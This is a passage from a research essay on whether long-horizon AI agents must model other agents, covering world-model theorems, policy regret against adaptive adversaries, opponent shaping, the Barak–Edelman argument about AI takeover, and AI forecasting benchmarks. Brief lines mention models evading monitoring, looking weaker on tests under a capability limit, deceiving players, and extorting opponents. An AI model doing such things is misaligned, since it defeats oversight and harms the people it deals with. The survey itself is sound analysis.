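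Anthropic would itself be subject to such a limit, so it has an interest in the argument, but OpenAI's history supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Lawmakers have faced the same problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that planned AI laws largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the way to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. (Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again.)

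In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much of a limit's effect developers could offset. Among 19 models that anyone can download, ability rose by 6.9 points a year at a given perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would slow progress to about 52% of its speed without the limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

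However, these models came from a period without a limit, so the estimate is open to Lucas's objection. Developers who could no longer gain from pretraining would probably put more money and researchers into reinforcement learning. If that raised the 6.9 points by half, progress would continue at 78% of its old speed. But reinforcement learning might run out of easy gains without better pretrained models to build on. Ivanov acknowledges that the trend may not hold under a limit.

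Kaplan suggests also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A limit on overall ability would remove developers' reason to switch to reinforcement learning, but it would encourage them to make their models look weaker in tests.

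## Does competence over long horizons require a model of the other agents?

An AI system pursuing a distant outcome would benefit from predicting how rivals, customers and regulators will react, but it is harder to show that it must predict their reactions to do well. The most general result is from Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem doesn't mention other agents, and it covers them only if they behave in certain ways.

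### What the theorem says

In the theorem, an *environment* consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. A *world model* is an estimate of these probabilities. Suppose a bakery uses a pricing system, and a rival's software randomly matches half of the bakery's price cuts. The state is the two shops' current prices, and one of the probabilities is the 0.5 chance that the rival matches a cut.

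A goal is made up of one or more sub-goals, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. The *goal depth*, *n*, is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The *failure rate*, *δ*, bounds how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of one half achieves it at least 40% of the time.

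The theorem concerns an agent that meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, including goals that offer a choice between several sequences. Richens and colleagues proved that someone who knows how the agent would act under each goal can work out any probability *p* in the environment, with an error of at most

*√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*.

For a probability of one half, this gives:

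| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. At depth 1,001, the largest error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 is again 0.07.

### How the proof works

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible tasks. For the bakery's system, both would involve cutting the price 50 times and returning to the usual prices after each cut. The "low" task succeeds if the rival matches at most *k* of the cuts, and the "high" task succeeds if it matches more than *k*. The system commits itself with its first action, so the observer can see which task it has chosen. (That action and two sub-goals for each cut make a depth of 101.)

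The observer then raises *k* from 0 to 50, which makes the low task easier. A perfect system switches to the low task when *k* reaches the median number of matches, 25, and dividing that by 50 gives the probability, 0.5. A system with a failure rate of one half may choose the harder task as long as its chance of success there is at least half its chance on the easier one. It could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, so the observer's estimate would lie between 0.46 and 0.54. The error is therefore at most 0.04, while the general bound allows 0.10.

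Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model, but because these agents planned with an explicit model, it doesn't show that agents built without one will learn it.

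A companion theorem concerns agents that are perfect at goals due at the next step but may fail at any longer goal. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If all actions had the same chance, the agent could make the same choice whether that chance was 1% or 99%, so an observer can't use its choices to put any useful limit on the probabilities.

Goal depth is different from the length of the horizon. The goal "eventually reach this state" has a depth of 1 however long it takes, and in the environments the theorem covers, even an agent moving at random would get there in the end. The theorem applies when an agent must get a whole sequence of things right. Long projects usually require this, but a distant deadline alone doesn't.

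### Other agents as part of the environment

If the other agents follow fixed decision rules, we can treat them as part of the environment when applying the theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes this by fixing some agents' rules, which leaves an environment with fewer agents. The rival's software qualifies because it matches half of all cuts regardless of what happened before.

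Whether the world model then includes a model of the rival depends on what the state records. Suppose it records only whether the bakery sells out. If the rival matches half of the bakery's price cuts, and the bakery sells out after 20% of matched cuts and 80% of unmatched ones, a cut has a 50% chance of selling everything. The theorem requires the system to know only that figure, which doesn't determine how often the rival matches. The figure would also be 50% if the rival matched three-quarters of cuts and the bakery sold out after 40% of matched cuts and 80% of unmatched ones. If the state also records the rival's price, the system must also know the probability that the rival matches a cut.

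In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together, an agent must predict its partner's move, such as putting an onion in the pot, to fully predict the next state of the kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses this fact to test agents by asking them what state they expect next and reading the partner's expected move from the answer.

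### Agents who change

The theorem is harder to apply to people who adapt, because it assumes that the agent can see the whole state and that the environment is *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities never change. With experience, a rival might go from matching half of all cuts this year to matching 90% next year, so there is no single probability for the system to learn. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) lists such changes among the reasons existing world models can't support strategic planning among several agents.

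Counting the rival's beliefs and memories as part of the state can restore stationarity. The chance that the rival matches a cut might be 50% if it remembers no earlier cuts and 90% if it remembers ten, and these figures could stay the same. But the bakery's system can't see what the rival remembers, so it sees only part of this larger state.

The proof also needs the system to return to the same state 50 times. A rival that never forgets a cut can't return to its state before the first one. The tasks in the proof would then be impossible for any agent, so a system that knew nothing could do as well on them as the best possible agent. The theorem applies better if memories fade or the people in charge are replaced often enough for old situations to recur.

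Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise. The failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the low and high tasks would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. At depth 101, with a probability of one half and no failures, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to 0.11. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

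Cifuentes also proved that the result holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals still concern the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has. After choosing the likelier task, it can do as well as possible by acting at random until the right situations come up. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for being slow.

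If an agent's goals concerned only what it can observe, and everything in its world looked the same, it could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. A pricing system's goals are usually of this kind, because its owner wants profit, which the system can observe, and doesn't ask it to make the rival believe something in particular. The extension therefore doesn't show that the system must know what the rival believes.

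### Rivals of an unknown kind

Suppose some rivals match every price cut and others never do, and the bakery's system doesn't know which kind it faces. Whether it should cut its price depends on the rival. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system that does nearly as well as possible against both kinds must have different information in memory in the two cases when it decides whether to cut.

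"Nearly" here means that the system falls short of the best possible result by less than *½ργᵀg*, where *ρ* is the lowest chance that a good strategy reaches the decision, *T* is the most steps it can take to get there, *g* is the cost of choosing wrongly and *γ* is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If *ρ* is 0.8, *g* is $20 and *γ* is 0.95, the limit is about $4.80 when *T* is 10, but only 5 cents when *T* is 100. The theorem therefore constrains a system that discounts the future much less when the decision is far off.

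The kind of rival stays fixed throughout each episode, so the theorem suits an unfamiliar rival better than one who changes during the episode. A system that remembers which kind of rival it faces may still be unable to predict what the rival will do. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues is about recovering predictions from memory, but it assumes that the memory already holds enough information to determine the value of goals that test those predictions.

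*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to the case of a rival who changes. Suppose a system has to bet on whether the rival will match a cut. The chance is 80% under the rival's old rule and 20% under its new one. If the system's memory is the same under both rules, it must bet the same way. When the two rules are equally common, it will win half its bets instead of the 80% it could win if it knew the rule, a shortfall of 37.5%. Nayebi proved that the average shortfall on such bets can be low only if memory tracks which rule is in force.

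This seems to be the closest thing to a proof that success among adaptive agents requires a model of them. But it assumes tasks that reward predictions, and Nayebi stresses that no theorem can prove an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### How much an agent may leave out

The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to agents that are competent across many goals. An agent that pursues a single outcome may need to know far less, even if that outcome is years away. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximises one fixed reward in an environment about which nothing is known beforehand. With *n* states and *m* actions, the agent's best policy contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the world. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one action for each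 state.

An agent that follows many instructions can also leave parts of the world out of its model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents able to carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover only the states and actions that matter for those intentions. A system that manages a bakery might need to predict a rival's prices but not how the rival treats its staff.

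A more worrying gap is that tests can miss rare reactions. Suppose a regulator has a 1% chance of stepping in each week. In a test with 50 one-week attempts, there is about a 61% chance that it never does. A system that wrongly believed the regulator would never act would therefore make the same choices as one that knew the true figure, and could have a failure rate of zero. Yet over two years, the regulator has a 65% chance of stepping in at least once. Deeper goals would eventually expose the mistake, but at any given depth, some reactions are rare enough to miss.

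Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy, taken across all its goals, contains the information in the model. Their theorem doesn't show that the model is a separate part of the agent, or that the agent uses it to plan. An observer might be able to extract a prediction that the agent never uses.

This is still a stronger result than the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem actually shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a definite action instead of choosing at random. Conant and Ashby counted this set of responses as the model, but the response could be the same in every state. By that standard, a baker who charges $3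 whatever the rival does has a model of the rival. Nayebi avoids the problem by requiring a mix of tests on which an agent that always gave the same answer would often be clearly wrong.

### What agents learn in practice

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) looked for models of other agents in small neural networks that learned to play Overcooked. Their partners varied in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and each network could choose which job its partner did. The networks had no built-in component or reward for modelling their partners. After training, the researchers could still read the partners' speeds from the networks' memory with a simple statistical method. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, the networks gave the new partner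 the other job and soup production recovered.

Networks that couldn't choose their partner's job learned much less about the partner's speed than networks that could, and even less than networks trained with only one partner. This fits Nayebi's point that agents need to make only the distinctions that affect how well they do. It also suggests that the systems with the most influence over people may learn the best models of them during training.

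In another version, the networks couldn't see their partners. Those trained with varied partners still made 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for networks without memory. But every partner in these experiments shared the network's goal and followed a fixed policy, so the results provide little evidence about rivals who adapt.

Explicit models of other agents can also help. Wang and colleagues built a system that infers other agents' goals and beliefs from their actions. With limited training, its win rate in combat tasks based on the video game StarCraft was 54% higher than that of earlier world-model systems that also worked without central coordination. This result doesn't show that such models are necessary.

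One theorem even suggests that an explicit model isn't needed. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that agents designed without a model of their environment can settle into an approximate equilibrium with one another. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and the proof requires its starting assumptions to give some weight to the truth about that environment. These agents may still acquire information about one another, as the soup-making networks did.

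## Can a system cope with adaptive agents without modelling them?

A shop can find a good price without predicting its customers. It can try several prices, record what each one earns and use the better ones more often. Researchers in *online learning*, the study of systems that improve through repeated trials, have worked out when this approach succeeds against people who change their behaviour in response.

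### Two kinds of regret

These researchers usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the gap between its result and that of the best single action. To calculate ordinary regret, they replace the learner's action in every round of the record with one fixed action and leave everyone else's behaviour as it was. This works for a farmer who chooses between two weather forecasts each day, because the choice doesn't affect the weather. But a shop's rivals would have set different prices if it had charged $3 all year instead of changing its price. Ordinary regret ignores this, which is the mistake Lucas found in economic forecasts.

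Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined *policy regret* to correct it. Let *fₜ* be the loss in round *t*, between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. If the learner plays *x₁, …, x_T*, the two measures are

*ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)*

*policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(y, …, y)*,

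where *y* is whichever fixed action makes the second sum smallest. In ordinary regret, the others react to what the learner really did. In policy regret, they react to a learner who has played *y* from the start.

The two measures can conflict completely. Suppose a shop chooses between two layouts each morning. The shop is invented, but its payoffs follow an example in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018). If today's layout is the same as on the last two days, the shop earns $50. If the last two days had the same layout and today's is different, the novelty brings in $100. If the last two days had different layouts, regular customers stay away and the shop earns nothing.

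Over 1,000 days, a shop that never changes its layout earns $50,000, the best possible result. Yet its ordinary regret is about $50,000, because on any given day the other layout would have earned twice as much. A shop that changes its layout every day earns almost nothing, but its ordinary regret is close to zero because on any given day the other layout would have earned nothing either. Policy regret ranks the shops correctly, at zero for the first and about $50,000 for the second. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also proved that the conflict between ordinary regret and policy regret disappears when both sides pursue their own interests with learning algorithms that change course gradually.

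### A first move that others never forgive

A learner does well if its policy regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Arora and colleagues call whatever sets the losses the *adversary*, and they proved that no learner can guarantee doing well against every adversary that has unlimited memory.

To prove this, suppose the learner has two actions, A and B. At least one of them, say A, has at least a 50% chance of being its first move. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. After that, it assigns a loss of 1 in every round if the first move was A, and no loss if it was B. Over a million rounds, the learner can expect to lose at least about 500,000, although a learner who always played B would have lost nothing. With 100 possible first moves, the adversary could assign losses after every first move except the least likely one, and the learner would expect to lose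 at least 99% of the maximum. Its ordinary regret would still be zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its losses.

In practice, a first move can provoke an irreversible reaction. Facebook's announcement of Libra was close to such a move, since none of the later changes to the product won over the regulators. A company might learn by trial and error how to get a currency approved if it could launch a thousand of them, each to regulators who had forgotten the last, but Facebook had only one launch.

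The theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about this particular adversary beforehand, so the evidence needed to build a model arrives only after the penalty has begun. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model would have protected the learner. A model can help if it draws on evidence from before the first move, such as how a regulator has treated other companies.

Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that models the learner. It runs a copy of Exp3, a standard learning algorithm, and sets the loss for each action to the probability that Exp3 is about to choose it. Exp3 ends up choosing among its actions at random and keeps losing at a steady rate. A player that always chose the same action would lose less and less per round, because the copy would learn to avoid that action and the loss for it would fall.

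### Waiting for reactions to settle

Learning becomes possible, without a model of who is reacting or why, if the adversary remembers only the learner's last *m* actions. In Arora and colleagues' method, the learner repeats one action for a batch of more than *m* rounds and records the average loss. An ordinary learning algorithm then treats the batch as one round and picks the next action. For the first *m* rounds of a batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, it behaves as if the learner had always played the current one, which is what policy regret requires.

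Suppose the ordinary algorithm's regret over *J* rounds is √*J*. With *T* rounds in batches of length *τ*, the policy regret is then at most

*√(Tτ) + Tm/τ + τ*.

Longer batches give the algorithm fewer results to learn from, which raises the first term. With shorter batches, other agents spend more of the time reacting to something the learner has stopped doing, which raises the second. The table shows the bound for a million rounds, in which the learner could lose at most a million.

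| Rounds per batch | Adversary remembers 1 round | Adversary remembers 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 103,000 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 20,100 | 210,100 |
| 1,000 | 33,600 | 52,600 |
| 10,000 | 110,100 | 112,000 |

If the memory is short, the best batches contain about *T*^(1/3) rounds and the regret is of order *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that means batches of about 100 rounds and a regret of around 10,000, compared with around 1,000 against an environment that doesn't react.

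No method can do much better in general. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that *T*^(2/3) is the best achievable rate for a learner that sees only its own results, even if the only reaction is a fixed penalty each time it changes its action. Such a learner has to switch between actions to compare them, and every switch incurs the penalty.

When the only reaction is a switching charge, also seeing what its other actions would have earned helps a learner avoid this. But Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved that this information doesn't help against adversaries in general, even ones that remember only one round. In their construction, most of today's loss depends on yesterday's action, so knowing what every action would have earned today reveals little about what would have happened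 if the learner had acted differently yesterday.

### When a short memory is not short enough

People can keep reacting to an action after they have forgotten it. Suppose a baker's rival looks only at last week's prices, and charges a low price if either shop did so that week. If the baker cuts prices once, the rival charges a low price the next week, and its own low price then leads it to do the same every week after that. Laws can work in the same way, since a rule often stays in force long after everyone has forgotten the scandal behind it.

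In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out that an early move can change play long after every player has forgotten it. They compare a learner's results with those of strategies that respond to what others do, as well as with those of fixed actions. They prove that a learner can achieve low regret by this standard only if its opponents cannot respond in completely different ways to every different past. Their algorithms rely on the slightly stronger assumption that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially.

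*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the reaction to about √*T* over *T* rounds, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. This limit covers an opponent who makes many tiny adjustments, but not one who imposes a permanent penalty.

A learner can also have too many strategies to test. If it must choose one of two actions in each of 10 situations at each of three steps, it has about a billion strategies, and an opponent could respond harshly to all but one of them. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds until there have been about as many rounds as strategies. This is true even if the opponent remembers only the current strategy and always responds to it in the same way. Learning becomes practical if the opponent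 responds similarly to similar strategies, because testing one strategy then provides information about many others.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended this work to games in which the learner sees only part of the situation, as when a company can't see its rival's plans. The regret is of order √*T*, or 1,000 for a million rounds ignoring constants, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. But the method uses a model of the other agent. The learner keeps a set of explanations that fit the data so far, each covering both how the world works and how the opponent responds. It picks the strategy that looks best under the most favourable explanation and plays it for a while, discarding the first few results while the opponent settles. If the new data contradict the explanation, the learner stops early and picks again.

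This doesn't prove that the model makes the faster rate possible. Arora assumes that the opponent's way of responding never changes and belongs to a known family, whereas batching works even if it changes from round to round. The method also needs time to settle after each change of strategy. If a past strategy's influence falls by 10% each round, the learner should allow about 145 rounds per change in a run of a million rounds. If it falls by 1%, the learner should allow about 1,450. The result concerns how much data the learner needs, and the calculations may be impossibly slow.

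### Strategies that work whatever others do

In some games, a player can ignore how the opponent will react because no reaction can hurt the player. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. The fugitive at the three bridges has such a strategy if the pursuer cares only about whether the fugitive dies. This strategy gives the fugitive the same chance of survival wherever the pursuer waits.

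*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that used this idea to beat four top professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands. Libratus learned by playing against itself, without data on how people play. Earlier programs worked out the later stages of a hand by assuming that the opponent would follow a particular strategy, so opponents could exploit them by switching to another. Libratus instead looked for play that would leave opponents no better off whatever they did. The professionals did look for weaknesses, and Libratus used their bets to decide which parts of its strategy to work out in more detail, but it didn't try to predict how they would play.

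This safety means giving up possible gains against predictable opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. A player who always plays paper instead will win until the opponent notices and switches to scissors.

The guarantee also disappears with more players or partly shared interests. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if three players each work one out separately and take their own place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Their program Pluribus still beat leading professionals at six-player poker. It didn't adapt to its opponents' habits, although its planning allowed each player to switch among four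 ways of playing the rest of the hand. Its success shows that the method can work without the guarantee, at least in a game where players gain little by cooperating.

Sometimes the rules make one choice best whatever the others do, so an agent doesn't need to predict them. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $100 should bid $100. If they bid $70, they might lose the painting to someone who bid $80, and if they bid $130, they might have to pay $120 for it.

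This simplicity may not last when the interaction repeats, because a choice that is best in every single round can be a poor one once others respond to it in later rounds. A seller who sees a firm bid $100 every week can set next week's reserve price at $95, so the firm has a reason to bid less. The same problem arises in the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, where each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other. In the version Liu and colleagues use, two learners with low ordinary regret end up betraying each other and earn 0.2 each per round. If both start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, they earn 0.6 each.

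Binding commitments can also reduce the need for prediction. A café that signs a one-year contract for beans at a fixed price needn't forecast what its supplier would otherwise charge. A player can also commit to a strategy and let the others adjust. The best commitment depends on how they will adjust, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora note the player can learn by announcing different strategies and watching the responses. That again takes many tries, and each announcement has to be credible even though the player has abandoned earlier ones. Contracts also bind only the people who sign them, as with the courier firm's two-year contracts.

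### Partners with habits of their own

Training against copies of itself prepares an agent less well for cooperating with people. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in the cooking game Overcooked. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people. In a narrow kitchen, such an agent might wait for its partner to step aside, as its copies always did, while the person waits for it to move. Agents that trained with a program imitating recorded human play did better with people.

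Later work showed that human data isn't essential. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained agents with varied artificial partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. These agents worked better with people than agents trained with an imitation of human play did. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues found that practising in a great many kitchens also helped, even with only one training partner.

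These agents may still have models of their partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues found such models in the soup-making networks they studied. Varied training therefore shows that designers don't need to supply a model of people, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without one.

In Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances while fighting over a map of Europe. Researchers at Meta reported in 2021 that a program trained from scratch was superhuman in a two-player version, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the seven-player game, a program trained the same way did poorly against programs that had learned from human play. Its strategy suited a group of players like itself, as one player's spacing can in the Lemonade Stand Game.

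Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, therefore used records of human games to predict what people would do and say. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found in 2024 that Cicero was strong mainly because of its moves, and was less good at persuading and deceiving people. By 2025, general language models could play the full game without special training, though they still depend on human data because they learn from what people have written.

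### Shaping what others learn

A system can use batching to wait for other agents' reactions to settle, or play an equilibrium strategy so that those reactions can't harm it. In *opponent shaping*, the system tries to steer the reactions by choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns to do.

Suppose the baker from earlier always matches the rival's price at once. Every price the rival tries then applies to both shops, and the rival makes the most profit at $4, so it will learn to charge that if it experiments. Both shops then make $180 a day, compared with $160 at the usual equilibrium of $3, and their customers pay a dollar more per loaf. The baker can follow this simple rule without predicting the rival from day to day, though someone had to work out what the rival would learn from it.

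In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a learning method that calculates how an action will change the opponent's next step of learning and takes that into account. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners usually came to cooperate, while ordinary learners came to betray each other. LOLA relies on a model of how the opponent learns. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues showed that a system can discover how to shape an opponent's learning by trial and error, without such a model. Their system played many long series of games, each against a fresh opponent, and learned which early moves led to better results later in a series. Against simple learners, it found a strategy of extortion, in which the opponent's best response gave the system most of the benefit. Researchers have since tried opponent shaping with language models.

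Lu's system needed a supply of opponents who hadn't met it before. A company dealing with a single national regulator can't start over with a new one, and its early mistakes affect their later dealings. Opponent shaping without a model is therefore hardest where influence would be most valuable.

### How many tries does a distant goal allow?

Trial and error works well when other agents soon forget, their reactions are reversible, and the learner can try many times. An online advertising system that bids in a million auctions a day may meet all three conditions. In the table's best case, its loss relative to the best fixed action is at most about 2% of the maximum.

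A courier firm that sets its price once a week has 104 rounds in two years. Suppose its rival's reactions depend on the last three weeks. The best batches are then about 11 weeks long, which leaves time for nine tries, and the firm could still lose up to 73 of a possible 104. Realistic constants would make this worse. Trial and error might do much better in practice, since the bound allows for the worst case, but the theorem guarantees the firm little.

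A longer horizon can lower or raise the upper bound on the firm's loss. Over 20 years with the same rival, the bound falls from about 70% of the maximum possible loss to 30%, because the firm has more tries. But a longer horizon also brings in agents who react more slowly and remember for longer. If a regulator's decisions depended on the firm's last two years of prices, the bound would exceed the maximum possible loss even over 20 years.

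Equilibrium play doesn't require many tries against the real opponent, but it works only when interests are purely opposed and the rules are known. Few long-term goals meet those conditions. The courier firm and its rival would both suffer from a price war, and the regulator isn't trying to make either of them lose. A system that gets few tries and faces lasting reactions therefore has to rely on caution, on commitments from others, or on predictions based on what people have done before.

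## Can reactions be predicted well enough for modelling to pay?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that over long horizons, predictions based on people's past behaviour are usually too inaccurate to help a planner, and that a far more intelligent planner wouldn't do much better. Many agents, each hard to predict, interact for years, and small early differences lead to very different results. Barak and Edelman therefore expected superior intelligence to matter a great deal in engineering and much less in running a company or a country.

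In an invented example, a bakery's monthly sales vary around an average because of what its rivals and customers do, and 80% of any departure from the average carries over to the next month. An analyst who understands today's market perfectly can remove 64% of the variance from a forecast one month ahead, compared with always predicting the average. At six months the analyst removes 7%, and at a year only 0.5%. Barak and Edelman compared this with weather forecasting, where heavy computation helps most over days to weeks.

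Barak and Edelman also thought that an AI with long-term goals would face people helped by short-term AI systems, which discussions of AI taking control often overlook. These short-term systems do work such as writing software or designing bridges, and people can check that work before using it. They imagined one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and expected the AI chief executive to have little advantage, if any. If they are right, society would lose little by giving up long-term AI systems.

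### Replies to Barak and Edelman

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Barak and Edelman's argument suits quantities that settle towards an average, whereas resources and technology accumulate. Suppose two firms start out equal and reinvest everything they earn, one growing by 12% a year and the other by 10%. After 30 years the first is 72% larger, although neither had to predict more than a year ahead. Barak and Edelman answered that one can divide the future into a trend, which simple rules capture well, and noise, which nobody can predict. They may be right about forecasting, but a firm can benefit from growing faster than its rivals without forecasting the economy 30 years ahead.

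Barak and Edelman had also pointed to Swedish army tests, in which chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in some professions with shorter horizons, such as medicine. One commenter replied that these scores don't show that intelligence is of little use to a chief executive. If boards also select for charisma or experience, the people they choose will be less exceptional in intelligence, even if more intelligence would always help.

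Another reply was that a system with no advantage in long-term planning would make short plans in areas where it had an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. People working with AI tools may also stop outperforming AI systems working alone. Barak and Edelman themselves noted that people working with chess programs once beat programs playing alone. Organisers seem to have stopped holding major tournaments for such teams after the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer added anything.

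### AI forecasters and professionals

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related prediction that is easier to test in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at some tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) treats forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too.

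Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them on dataset questions, which concern published figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from platforms where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute's earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had described a trend pointing to parity in November.

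"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so they may well be somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, in which people worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The newest AI systems also answered entirely different questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*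 adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps. With so many systems taking the test, one may pass by luck.

Another objection is that the AI systems see market prices and may copy them. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none demonstrably beat the market price they had been given, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but neither has been shown to add much to the information already in the price.

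Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old human baseline by recruiting ten professionals each season. It hides their forecasts from the bots and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. The last column below shows what the average score would mean for a yes-or-no question.

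| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast where professionals say 80% and are right |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The summer 2026 gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported. De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. (He now works with an AI forecasting company.)

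So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting holds as they worded it, since AI has caught up with trained people but not clearly passed them. But AI would also have to match people before overtaking them, and we can't yet tell from the scores where it will stop improving. The scores are also little evidence for or against Barak and Edelman's claim, because most of the questions concern events a few months away. In Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), which covers the spring season, every event was due by May.

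### AI persuaders and professionals

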